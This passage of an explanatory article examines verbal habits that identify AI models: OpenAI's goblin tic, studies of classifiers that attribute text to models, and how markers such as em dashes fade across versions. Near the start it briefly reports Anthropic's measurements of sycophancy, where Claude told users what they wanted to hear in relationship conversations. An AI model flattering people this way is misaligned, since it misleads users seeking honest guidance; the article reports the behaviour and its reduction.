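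No other developer seems to have published a similar account of a word habit. The closest account that includes measurements is Anthropic's, on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships. It then created artificial conversations about relationships to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6 and also improved in other areas.

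In that case Anthropic wanted the effect to spread, but the pattern is similar in that training aimed at one kind of conversation coincided with changes in others. Anthropic did not trace the original sycophancy to a reward, and Opus 4.7 may differ from its predecessor in other ways that contributed to the improvement.

### What each fix changed

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. In its release note, which devicebase reproduces, OpenAI said it was doing so to simplify the options and improve response quality, and that Nerdy users would move to the default personality. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking then fell sharply, and OpenAI attributes the drop to this change. If the former Nerdy users had then seen goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, mentions across ChatGPT would have fallen by about two thirds without any further training.

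The company also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words. Without the filtering, a new model could still learn the habit from old answers in its SFT data, even with the reward gone. The reward, if kept, could also produce new mentions of goblins after the data had been filtered. Few useful answers need to mention goblins, so filtering probably loses much less useful data here than it did for bold type and lists, where Zhang and colleagues had to delete more than half their data.

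Both measures came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI never offered GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, but the model mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy answers. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing the model in Codex. OpenAI's post has no figures for a model trained after both measures were in place, so it doesn't show how well they worked.

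For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI used a prompt instruction instead. Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* reported that the prompt twice included an instruction never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Random Chaos' *OpenAI's Codex system prompt bans GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins* notes that the prompts for earlier models in the same file had no such rule. The GPT-5.5 prompt also discouraged emoji and em dashes, so it could hide several well-known tics.

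An instruction like this does not change the model's weights. OpenAI published a command that deletes every line mentioning goblins from the prompt and then starts Codex. Other services that used GPT-5.5 did not have these lines in their prompts. Gizmodo describes a Google employee's chat logs with agents running on GPT-5.5, at least one of which had used "goblin" several times in a day. An OpenAI employee who works on Codex replied that this was "indeed one of the reasons" for the instruction.

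Arena, which runs the chatbot leaderboard, provided broader evidence from outside OpenAI. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena's announcement of a chart of creature words in successive GPT models. Arena confirmed the trend and said it had no instruction against gremlins on its side. This supports OpenAI's description of the habit, but OpenAI's explanation still depends on rewards and training data that only OpenAI has examined.

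### What a goblin can reveal about its source

If an answer is known to come from either GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, how well a needless mention of a goblin identifies the model depends on the personality the user chose. Under the Nerdy personality, the word was about 40 times as common in GPT-5.4, so it would be strong evidence for that model. Under the default personality it was only 1.6 times as common, which is hardly any evidence. Under Professional, mentions fell, so the word would be evidence for GPT-5.2. A reader who has only the text usually doesn't know which personality was used.

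The word may therefore be better evidence of the setting than of the version. In the period OpenAI measured, Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT answers but two-thirds of goblin mentions. A mention was thus about 78 times as likely to come from a given Nerdy answer as from a given answer of another kind. Seeing one multiplies the odds that the answer came from Nerdy by 78, from 1:39 to 2:1.

These odds apply only to texts already known to come from ChatGPT. OpenAI's post doesn't compare its models with Claude or Gemini, so it can't show whether mentioning goblins is evidence that an OpenAI model wrote a text. The tic might help to identify the model family, but it wouldn't help much to distinguish GPT-5.4 from GPT-5.5, since the later model inherited it.

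Testing a model for the habit is also harder than it sounds. Shortly before OpenAI published its explanation, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* tested five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, by asking each model several short questions ten times each. One question asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n". Without a system prompt, GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times, GPT-5.4 three times and GPT-5.5 never. Measuring the tic with this question would have ranked the three models in the wrong order.

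One-word answers leave no room for a metaphor, so they may not reveal the habit. GPT-5.5 also didn't mention goblins when asked a more open question about what it would like to discuss in a conversation on fantasy and adventure. But ten answers are too few to detect a rare word. A model that mentioned goblins in 1 in 100 such answers would produce none in ten answers about 90 per cent of the time. The author took the results as evidence that RLHF was not the cause, but OpenAI's account soon suggested that it was.

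If a sample of text doesn't mention goblins, that is therefore only weak evidence that it came from some other model. The prompts may not have triggered the habit, or the service may have told the model to avoid it. The developer can also change a habit without changing the model's name. OpenAI (2026) describes in its release notes a March update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…", so samples from before and after the update could differ in the kind of phrase that someone might use to recognise the model.

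## Experiments in naming the model behind a text

A stray mention of a goblin is only one clue, and most texts contain nothing so distinctive. Researchers usually train a classifier on thousands of answers from known models so that it learns the differences itself. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this for five chat systems in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*. Their classifier identified the right system 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

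The systems were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Their developers have since replaced all five, so the exact figure is out of date, but later researchers have largely kept the method.

### How the experiment works

Sun and colleagues gave all five systems the same prompts from UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They collected 11,000 answers from each system and labelled every answer with its source. They trained the classifier on 10,000 answers per system and tested it on the remaining 1,000.

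The classifier starts as a language model adapted to turn a text into a long list of numbers. A final layer converts that list into one score for each candidate, and training adjusts the classifier until the true source tends to score highest. The classifier uses only the first 512 tokens (a few hundred words) of each answer. In the test, its prediction is the candidate with the highest score.

Every model should get the same prompts, because otherwise the classifier could learn what the models wrote about instead of how they wrote. *MultiGhostBench* (Greco, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) shows this risk. It used five recent models to generate 928 book-length texts in six languages. In the books used to train the classifier, DeepSeek wrote only literature and fiction, while the two Gemini models wrote none. One classifier scored 0.956 out of 1 on Italian books when the models wrote in the same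 genres as in the training data, but 0.676 when they wrote in other genres. Part of that drop may have come from Gemini's new books, which included fiction, because the classifier could have learned from its training data that Gemini never wrote fiction.

### What the classifier relies on

To find out which features mattered, Sun and colleagues altered the answers in several ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version. They repeated this for four small, open, post-trained models (versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) and for their base versions. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy in per cent.

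| Text given to the classifier | Five chat systems | Four open chatbots | Their base versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1 | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Without punctuation or formatting | 95.1 | 93.8 | 75.4 |
| The same words in random order | 88.9 | 88.9 | 68.3 |
| Formatting marks only | 73.1 | 77.7 | 38.5 |
| Paraphrase | 91.4 | 92.2 | 71.7 |
| Chinese translation | 91.8 | 92.7 | 74.0 |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1 | 57.5 | 44.7 |
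| *Guessing* | *20.0* | *25.0* | *25.0* |

Most of the signal is in the choice of words. With the words shuffled, the classifier still named the right chat system 88.9 per cent of the time. A much simpler program that only counts and weights words and pairs of neighbouring words reached 85.5 per cent. Some of its heaviest weights for ChatGPT were on "certainly", "such as" and "overall", and for Claude on "according to" and "based on". Claude also used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four systems.

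The first token of an answer was enough to identify the model with about 50 per cent accuracy. ChatGPT often began with "Certainly", while Claude tended to begin by referring to the text in the prompt. Such openings are easy to recognise but are also the easiest part of an answer to delete.

For the test on formatting, the researchers replaced all the ordinary text with a placeholder and kept only bold and italic type, headings, lists and code blocks. A classifier still named the right model 73.1 per cent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed from the other four in writing many answers with no bold type or headings. But even when Sun and colleagues told the four open chatbots to answer in plain text, a new classifier named the right one 91.4 per cent of the time.

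Accuracy hardly fell when GPT-4o mini paraphrased or translated the answers, which Sun and colleagues take as evidence that meaning matters more than exact wording. But a paraphrase usually keeps other features of the original too, which can include its length, the order of its points and many of its words. Summaries keep less of this, and accuracy on summaries of the chat systems' answers was only 58.1 per cent. That is still almost three times the rate for guessing, so the models also seem to differ in what their answers include.

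Each classifier was retrained on thousands of texts that GPT-4o mini had rewritten in the same way as the test texts. Someone with a disputed paraphrase usually doesn't know which program or person rewrote it, so they can't prepare matching training examples. A classifier trained only on original answers would probably do worse, but this experiment doesn't measure by how much.

### How much of the fingerprint comes from post-training

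Models already differ a good deal before post-training. The classifier named the right base model 87.3 per cent of the time, against 96.3 per cent for the post-trained versions (see table). When the models were compared two at a time, accuracy was less than two percentage points higher for the post-trained versions in five of the six pairs. The exception was Llama and Qwen, where it was 97.8 per cent for the post-trained versions and 81.7 per cent for the base versions. Confusion between those two base models therefore probably explains most of the overall difference.

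Post-training seems to have a larger effect on which features set the models apart. Formatting marks alone identified the post-trained models with 77.7 per cent accuracy but the base models with only 38.5 per cent, where guessing would get 25. The post-trained models also had distinctive first words, while the base models mostly shared theirs, such as "the", "and" and "of". Qiu and colleagues likewise found that differences in formatting, openings and closings became pronounced during SFT.

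The post-trained models responded to conversations from UltraChat, while the base models continued text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. A question is more likely to lead to a numbered list than the middle of a web page is, so the difference in prompts may account for part of the gap in formatting.

The models also chose tokens differently. The post-trained models always took the most probable next token, while the base models chose with some randomness and a penalty for repetition. Randomness could blur a model's habits, but probably not by much. When Sun and colleagues varied how the post-trained Llama chose tokens, their classifier distinguished the outputs of two methods with at most 59.6 per cent accuracy, where guessing would get 50.

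Other evidence confirms that base models have fingerprints. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) had six base models continue a million web pages from their first 50 characters. Their classifier named the right model 85.0 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing. A simpler classifier that used only the counts of individual word pieces reached 49.2 per cent after training on a million texts from each model. Sun and colleagues' similar word-counting program reached 83.7 per cent on the four open chatbots after training on only 10,000 texts from each. Their task was easier because there were fewer candidates and the program also counted word pairs, but the gap is large enough to suggest that post-training makes models' vocabulary more distinctive.

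Some of the features that helped identify the base models look like leftovers from preparing the training data. The most useful ones for Pythia included "Category" and fragments of web links. For Sarashina2, a Japanese model, they included strings such as "XXXX", which often replace telephone numbers or email addresses. A chatbot would rarely produce such strings when answering a question.

The features that distinguish the base models may largely disappear during post-training, and new ones may replace them. Dividing 87.3 by 96.3 therefore doesn't show that nine tenths of a chatbot's fingerprint comes from pretraining. A direct test would be to train a classifier on base models and see whether it recognises their post-trained versions, but neither team reports one.

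A classifier can sometimes tell models apart by their text even when only the random seed differed in training. Suzuki and colleagues trained three models of the same size on the same data, varying only the seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the training texts. Their classifier identified the right model 46.1 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. For models of three different sizes trained on the same data, accuracy was 55.6 per cent.

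The same thing happened on a small scale in supervised fine-tuning. Three copies of one base model, trained on the same examples in different orders, could be told apart about 40 per cent of the time. These effects are real but weak, and those from pretraining faded as the models saw more data. A developer's choices of data and rewards probably affect a finished chatbot's fingerprint far more.

### Eight newer models with fewer obvious cues

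Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, used newer models and removed the obvious cues step by step. They gave 799 prompts to one model from each of eight families: GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 32B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemma 4 31B. Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. They put all the answers to a given prompt in the same set, either training or test, so the classifier could not benefit from having seen another model's answer to that prompt.

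Their main classifier was logistic regression, a simple method that gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. They tried it with different groups of features. One covered length, layout, punctuation and repetition, and another counted words, word pairs and short runs of characters. The full set also included measures of grammar and vocabulary, and a list of numbers, produced by an OpenAI model, that represents the text's meaning. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

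| Version of the text | Length, layout and punctuation | Words and characters | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4 | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| Beginning and end removed | 48.8 | 76.3 | 76.1 |
| Formatting also removed | 41.9 | 72.5 | 71.9 |
| Capitals, punctuation and symbols also removed | 25.6 | 67.8 | 67.0 |
| Full paraphrase | 48.1 | 68.2 | 71.9 |
| Full paraphrase with all these cues removed | 23.1 | 53.9 | 55.9 |

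Removing the beginning and end meant cutting the first and last 15 words of any answer longer than 50 words. This lowered accuracy by about five points, so stock openings and closings help the classifier, but it doesn't depend on them. By the fourth row, the text was only lower-case words, with no tics of punctuation or layout, yet accuracy was still more than five times chance.

Paraphrasing, by contrast, weakened the evidence from words more than the evidence from layout, as one would expect from its instructions. GPT-4o mini had to reword every passage but broadly keep the paragraphs and lists, and aim for a length within about 15 per cent of the original. Combining the paraphrase with the removal of surface cues weakened both kinds of evidence, and accuracy fell to 55.9 per cent.

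Modarres and colleagues do not say outright whether they trained a new classifier for each version of the text. However, they recalculated the features for every version and fitted the preparatory steps, such as choosing which words to count, on the training texts in each round, which implies that they retrained the classifier too. If so, the 55.9 per cent has the same limitation as the paraphrase results of Sun and colleagues. It applies only to an investigator who can alter the training texts in exactly the way that someone altered the disputed one.

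### Why one study reports 97 per cent and the other 81

The two studies differ in too many ways for the gap between 97.1 and 81.4 per cent to show that newer models are harder to tell apart. Modarres and colleagues had eight candidate models, while Sun and colleagues had five, and they trained their classifier on about 640 answers per model instead of 10,000. Their classifier was also much simpler. On answers without punctuation or formatting, Sun and colleagues' fine-tuned language model reached 95.1 per cent, about ten points more than their word-counting program.

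The two simple classifiers that used word counts offer a fairer comparison. They scored 85.5 per cent with five candidates and 80.1 per cent with eight. The extra candidates and far fewer training texts could easily account for the difference. Relative to guessing, the newer, eight-candidate result is stronger, at 6.4 times the chance rate compared with 4.3.

The gap between the figures after rewriting is also smaller than it looks. Sun and colleagues' 91.4 per cent is for a paraphrase alone, so it should be compared with the 71.9 per cent in the second table, not the 55.9. On that comparison, paraphrasing lowered the score by about six points in one experiment and ten in the other.

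### Length, task and language

A few hundred words are usually enough for these classifiers to reach nearly their full accuracy. In tests by Sun and colleagues, accuracy improved little beyond 256 tokens. When they asked the four open chatbots for a paragraph of at most 100 words, a classifier correctly identified which chatbot wrote it 93.0 per cent of the time.

Modarres and colleagues got much lower figures for short texts, but under much harder conditions. They had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the answers, then removed surface cues and took 50-word excerpts. The classifier named the right model for about 22 per cent of excerpts from the beginning or middle and 27 per cent of those from the end, compared with about 50 per cent of the full edited answers. It did better on the unedited texts at every length.

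The task can matter as much as the length. Modarres and colleagues trained the classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth, with 40 prompts for each of five tasks. Accuracy was 95.3 per cent for arguments and advice, 87.8 for creative writing and 84.7 for explanations. It fell to 39.4 per cent when the models had to combine supplied notes into one text, and to 35.9 when they had to rewrite a supplied passage. These last two tasks fix most of the content and much of the vocabulary, which leaves a model fewer choices that could identify it.

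These averages combine very different results for different models. The classifier recognised all 40 of Claude Haiku 4.5's texts based on notes and 30 of its 40 rewrites. For GPT-4.1, it recognised only six and five respectively, about as many as it would by guessing. The classifier may also have labelled many texts by other models "Claude", so that label isn't necessarily reliable for a rewritten text.

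A classifier can identify the model behind a text even when the task is narrow, if it has trained on the same task. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large analyse political statements under the same instructions. A small classifier trained on such analyses scored 0.978 out of 1 on analyses of new statements. Specialised tasks can also produce their own tics. In these analyses, GPT-5.2 used the phrase "not verifiable as stated" almost without variation.

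The same experiment tested whether a chatbot can name the model behind a text when asked. Without examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly among the four models 70.4 per cent of the time, while Llama 3.3 did no better than guessing. With 40 labelled examples, Claude reached 99.6 per cent and Llama only 38.7 per cent. A chatbot's opinion about which model wrote a text is therefore poor evidence when it has no examples, even if there are only four possible answers.

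Knowing the prompt can help a lot. Modarres and colleagues represented each answer's meaning as numbers, then subtracted the average for all eight models' answers to the same prompt. This removes what the answers share because of the prompt and leaves what is distinctive about each model. On rewriting tasks, it raised accuracy from 30.3 to 48.8 per cent. An investigator could try something similar by giving the prompt to every candidate model, but only if they know the prompt.

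Fingerprints exist in other languages too. Modarres and colleagues translated the prompts, trained new classifiers on the answers, and got 86.4 per cent in Persian and 83.6 per cent in Chinese, slightly more than in English. Classifiers trained in one language did much worse when tested in another, averaging 33.4 per cent across the six combinations. Training on English and testing on Chinese gave 39.0 per cent, but training on Persian and testing on English gave only 19.7. For these tests, they had to leave out the counts of words and characters, their best evidence within a single language.

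*Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts* (La Cava, Macko and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern with older models. The best classifiers scored about 0.93 out of 1 when trained on all 18 languages in the test, but the methods transferred poorly to unrelated languages.

Long texts and a multilingual classifier may make transfer between languages easier. On the books collected by Greco and colleagues, a language model pretrained on many languages and then trained on Italian books scored 0.981 on Spanish ones. Transfer to Chinese was harder, with an average score of 0.582. Classifiers based on word and character counts scored close to zero in most combinations of languages, even with whole books.

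### Models from the same family

Attribution becomes much harder when the candidates share a developer and much of their training. Sun and colleagues distinguished four sizes of Qwen2.5 with 59.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The two middle sizes were the hardest pair to separate, with 63.1 per cent accuracy.

Modarres and colleagues compared pairs of newer models from the same family, where guessing gets 50 per cent. Their results with all features ranged from 61.4 per cent for the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 to 94.4 per cent for two releases of Mistral Small. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini (79.4 per cent) and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 (82.9 per cent) fell in between. Models in the same family therefore don't always have a similar style. McGovern and colleagues had found that fingerprints often persist across sizes of one family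 and that a detector trained on one model easily recognises text from its relatives. Both findings can be true, since two related models may differ from each other in small ways and from other models in larger ones.

A classifier that is only moderately accurate on single texts can be useful when many texts are known to have the same source. A classifier distinguished Llama 3.1 70B from Llama 3.3 70B with 66.4 per cent accuracy. If it classified 25 answers from one of these models, and its errors were independent and equally common for both, the majority prediction would be correct about 96 per cent of the time. In practice, similar prompts may cause similar errors, so the gain would probably be smaller.

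The finest differences that Modarres and colleagues tested came from light fine-tuning. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small set of adjustments to add to them. After training on 1,200 mathematics problems, they could add the adjustments at full strength or at a fraction of it:

new weights = original weights + α × learned adjustments

The strength of the adjustment, α, runs from 0, which leaves the model unchanged, to 1, which applies the adjustment in full. The researchers tried seven strengths from 0.05 to 1 and had each version answer the same general prompts as before. Using words and characters, the classifier told the adjusted versions from the original 60.2 per cent of the time on average for Llama 3.1 8B and 70.5 per cent for Qwen3 8B. Versions with neighbouring strengths were much harder to tell apart, at 51.5 and 56.5 per cent. Even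 a little training on mathematics can change how a model writes about other things, but a single answer contains only weak evidence of the change.

### When the true source may not be on the list

All the accuracy figures so far come from closed-set tests, so they don't show how a classifier handles text from a model it wasn't trained on.

Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on answers from five of six models, then gave it answers from the model they had left out. When that model was Grok, the classifier attributed 82.8 per cent of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, possibly because the two models had learned from similar text. Because the errors were concentrated on one plausible name, a user might have had less warning that something was wrong than if they had been spread evenly over all five.

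This could badly mislead someone. Suppose that a thousand anonymous answers include 140 from each of the five models that the classifier knows and 300 from Grok. If the classifier is 97 per cent accurate on the known models, it would correctly label about 136 of ChatGPT's answers, but it would also label about 248 of Grok's answers as ChatGPT's. Only slightly more than a third of the answers labelled as ChatGPT's would really be from ChatGPT, despite the classifier's high accuracy on the models it knows.

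One remedy is to let the classifier return "none of these" when its best score is below some threshold. Greco and colleagues tested this by leaving out one of their five models at a time. Results generally got worse, and an unfamiliar model usually hurt them more than an unfamiliar genre did. The best classifiers still scored well when they had enough training books.

When trained on 10 to 30 books per model instead of one to five, the multilingual language model did worse on this test in English, Italian and Chinese. Greco and colleagues suggest that it may have become overconfident and assigned the unfamiliar books to models in its training data. A simpler classifier based on counts of words and characters improved with the additional books and came first in five of the six languages. The best classifier in a closed-set test may therefore not be the best when the source is unknown.

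Adding an "unknown" category and filling it with examples doesn't ensure that a classifier will recognise text from an unfamiliar model. Dietrich filled such a category with texts from Qwen and Llama, and the classifier scored 0.951 on it. But the training and test texts in the category came from the same two models. The classifier had learned to label Qwen and Llama as "unknown", so the score doesn't show what it would do with a new model.

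A text can be unfamiliar in other ways even if its source is on the list. The developer may have updated the model, the subject may be new, or a person may have edited the answer or deliberately imitated another model. These problems can occur together. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, report 74.27 per cent accuracy for their own method when both the subject area and the model version change, nine points better than the strongest alternative they tried.

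## How markers change from one model version to the next

Developers replace their models every few months, and a model's conspicuous stylistic habits often don't last from one version to the next. The marketing agency Graphite found that Claude Opus 5 used nearly 200 times as many em dashes as its successor, Claude Opus 5.5. Classifiers, which combine many subtler features, also lose accuracy on newer versions but still do far better than guessing.

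### Counting the visible habits

In *AI Tells*, a study for Graphite, Druck (2026) compared 10,000 articles that people wrote before ChatGPT existed with 90,000 articles by nine models on the same topics. Every model received the same prompt, which didn't ask it to sound human or avoid familiar habits. Franzen (2026) explains in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that Graphite counts a word, short phrase or pattern with a gap in it as a "tell" if it is common enough to measure and a model uses it at least twice as often as the human writers, after adjusting for the amount of text. Claude Opus 5, for example, used "less like a _ and more like" about 105 times as often as people did.

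The models had nearly 13,000 tells between them, not counting the em dash, and 65 per cent of these occurred in only one model family. GPT-6 Astra tended to use corrections such as "rather than" and "not simply", Claude Opus 5 tended to use superlatives such as "single most", and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to use formal connectives such as "furthermore". Tells like these are more useful for identifying a family than the 35 per cent that occurred in two or more.

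Many tells didn't last from one version to the next. Of all the tells that Druck found in GPT-5.6 Sol or its successor, GPT-6 Astra, 45 per cent occurred in both. Astra had about 3,700 tells and Sol slightly fewer, so they shared roughly 2,250, or about six in ten of Astra's tells.

The threshold also exaggerates the turnover. A phrase that falls from 2.1 times the human rate to 1.9 times drops off the list, though the model uses it almost as much as before. But some changes were large. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

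The best-known tells are fading. Druck tracked 11 of them, including the words "delve" and "landscape", and found that their average strength fell by 21 to 50 per cent, depending on the model family. Astra used well-known tells 29 per cent less often than the human writers did, but its overall word choice differed slightly more from theirs than Sol's had (0.109 versus 0.101 on Graphite's distance measure).

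Claude moved in the other direction. Graphite added Opus 5.5 to the comparison at the end of September 2026, and Franzen reports that it scored 0.052, down from 0.064 for Opus 5. The number of tells fell from 3,746 in Opus 4 to 3,059 in Opus 4.6, 2,666 in Opus 5 and 2,548 in Opus 5.5. New habits still appeared, with Opus 5.5 using "is especially helpful" 12 times as often as Opus 5 and "can help you" eight times as often.

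A habit can also grow and then shrink. Graphite's score for "mannered prose", which uses metaphor or flourish instead of plain statement, rose by 19 per cent between Opus 4 and Opus 5 and then fell by 37 per cent in Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5 assigned these scores, so they are less dependable than the word counts.

All these results describe how the models write web articles by default. A different task or an instruction about style could change them a lot. Graphite has published its articles and its list of tells, so other researchers can check the counts.

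### The em dash from version to version

The em dash shows how quickly a marker can rise and fall. In Freeburg's essays, the rate rose from about 4 per 1,000 words in GPT-4o to more than 10 in GPT-4.1, then fell below 2 in GPT-5.4. In Graphite's articles, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 88 per cent below the human one. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and Astra in September 2026, so the rate went from its peak to well below the human one in less than a year and a half. Claude's rate dropped even more suddenly, from 2.92 per 1,000 words in Opus 5, which was close to the human rate, to 0.015 in Opus 5.5, or about one em dash every 67,000 words.

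After a drop this large, an em dash is more likely to be a sign of a human writer than of the model. If a collection of text came half from Astra and half from Graphite's human writers, humans would have written about eight in nine of the em dashes. Someone who still treated the dash as a sign of ChatGPT would do much worse than guessing.

Dashes would, however, distinguish Opus 5 from Opus 5.5 very well if both wrote under Graphite's prompt. If dashes occurred at random, about 95 per cent of 1,000-word articles by Opus 5 would contain at least one, compared with 1.5 per cent of those by Opus 5.5. Real dashes tend to cluster, which would narrow the gap somewhat. A bigger problem is that users can tell a model to avoid dashes or delete them afterwards. Several dashes in a text would be strong evidence against Opus 5.5 in its default style, but a text without any could easily be an edited answer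 from Opus 5.

The spacing around em dashes may also help identify a model. In a small test, Keleher's *Your dashes suggest which model you're copy-pasting from* found that GPT-4.1 wrote 52 of its 58 em dashes without spaces, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 put spaces around all 62 of its own. Claude Opus 4.7 spaced 31 and left 19 unspaced, so spacing can also vary within a model family. Keleher describes the analysis as superficial.

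### Why familiar markers fade and new ones appear

Developers respond to complaints about markers. ChatGPT used to keep writing em dashes even when users told it not to, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen if you tell it not to use em dashes*. On November 14, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would now obey this request if users put it in their custom instructions, which apply to all their conversations. Digital Trends cautioned that the same request in an ordinary prompt might still fail. Gizmodo found replies to Altman from users who still got em dashes after changing the setting.

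OpenAI had not yet removed the em dash from ChatGPT's default style. heise online's *Sam Altman: ChatGPT uses fewer em dashes* reports that the company also said ChatGPT had become better at avoiding em dashes when users asked it to. From then on, the number of dashes in an answer depended more on whether the user had made that request.

Other changes did affect the default. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a more conversational personality for GPT-5.2 Instant on January 22, a more measured tone for it on February 10, and less "overly declarative phrasing" in GPT-5.3 Instant on March 3. OpenAI said the March changes reflected user feedback. GPT-5.5 Instant followed on May 5 with fewer gratuitous emoji, as Axios reported in *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), and an update on May 28 reduced its overly long and bullet-heavy answers. Three of these five changes left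 the model's name the same, including both changes to GPT-5.2 Instant, which has therefore had at least three slightly different styles.

Druck told Franzen that developers probably test for the best-known tells and try to remove them, though Graphite's counts can't confirm this. A developer that has noticed a word can filter it out of the training data, as OpenAI did with "goblin". But each version also brings new training examples and rewards, which can create unintended habits. Few users are likely to complain about "need not", so a developer has little reason to look for it.

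Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) suggest in *Beyond Via* that some researchers began to avoid "delve" in late 2023 and early 2024. They also had eleven models from four families rewrite abstracts from 2022, and found that the newer models had largely stopped using "delve" and "intricate". The decline of "delve" in published papers could therefore come from authors deleting it, models using it less, or both.

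Less notorious words help to separate these causes. In abstracts on the preprint site arXiv, "together" became less common and then rapidly more common. Authors had no obvious reason to delete it, but Geng and colleagues found that older and newer models differ in how much they use it. They estimate the combined effect of people and models on a word's frequency roughly like this:

observed frequency / expected frequency ≈ h + s₁ × (r₁ / r₀) + s₂ × (r₂ / r₀) + …

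The expected frequency continues the trend from before ChatGPT. People wrote a share h of the text without a model, and shares s₁ and s₂ passed through the two models. People use the word at rate r₀, and the models use it at rates r₁ and r₂.

Suppose one abstract in five passes through a model that uses "together" half as often as people do. The word's frequency will be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9 times what the old trend predicts. If the same authors then switch to a model that uses the word twice as often as people do, its frequency will rise to 0.8 + 0.2 × 2, or 1.2 times the prediction. The word's frequency falls and then rises even though the share of machine-edited abstracts never changes.

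*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) describes a similar turnover in Korean. Several words, including the verbs for "contribute" and "emphasize", peaked in 2024 or 2025 and then declined. These were the words GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, produced most often in a test, while models from 2026 favoured the words that were still rising. The pattern is consistent with a change in the models used but doesn't prove one. Whatever the cause, a list of marker words from 2024 would miss some machine-assisted abstracts from 2026. The study therefore recommends publishing tables of word frequencies instead of fixed lists, so that researchers can find new markers as models change.

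### Published text lags behind the models

A stylistic habit can keep spreading on the web after developers have begun to remove it from their models. The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, an archive of the web. The table shows how often some typical markers occurred per 10,000 words on pages published after ChatGPT's release. The vocabulary column combines 27 words, including "delve", "tapestry" and "underscore". The last column counts constructions such as "it's not just X, it's Y".

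| Snapshots from | Em dashes | AI-associated vocabulary | "Not just X" constructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 5.79 | 11.94 | 0.87 |
| Second half of 2023 | 4.20 | 21.42 | 1.88 |
| First half of 2024 | 5.32 | 25.66 | 1.90 |
| Second half of 2024 | 4.58 | 23.56 | 2.08 |
| First half of 2025 | 6.30 | 24.79 | 2.52 |
| Second half of 2025 | 8.58 | 28.15 | 2.72 |
| 2026, to July | 11.19 | 26.02 | 2.36 |

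Use of the listed words nearly doubled during 2023 and changed much less afterwards. Em dashes began to rise steadily only in 2025 and were still becoming more common in 2026, even though by then GPT-5.4 used far fewer of them than GPT-4.1 had. Use of the listed words dipped slightly in 2026, but one dip doesn't establish a lasting decline. The list also includes ordinary words such as "key" and "significant", so a steep fall in "delve" might not show in the overall figure.

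Part of the lag arises because archive snapshots include older pages that are still online, so a snapshot from 2026 can contain pages from 2023. Some writers also keep using older models or choose ones that still use many dashes. The amount of machine-written text is growing too. A detector found significant signs of AI authorship on 5.5 per cent of .com pages in the first half of 2025 and 9.4 per cent in 2026. If the number of such pages grows faster than the number of dashes on each one falls, dashes will become more common on the web as a whole. Bestvater and colleagues' figures can't be used to separate these effects or to measure the lag in months.

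Em dash use also rose at different times in different kinds of writing. In press releases from the US Congress, the rate stayed between 0.10 and 0.12 per 1,000 characters from 2021 to 2024, then rose to 0.217 in 2025, according to *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026). The share of releases with at least one em dash rose from about 13 to 24.8 per cent. The count includes only em dashes without spaces around them, so it would miss most of those from a model that adds spaces. Staff changes after the 2024 election may explain part of the rise.

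In scientific writing, the two best-known markers have moved in opposite directions. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) tracked abstracts from medRxiv, a site for medical preprints, and from three fields on arXiv. "Delve" rose sharply and then receded, while em dash use began to grow faster in all four collections. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* found at least one em dash in 4.23 per cent of medRxiv Discussion sections before ChatGPT's release and 11.58 per cent afterwards. Splitting the earlier papers at an arbitrary date gave a difference of only 0.13 percentage points, so the rise doesn't seem to continue an old trend.

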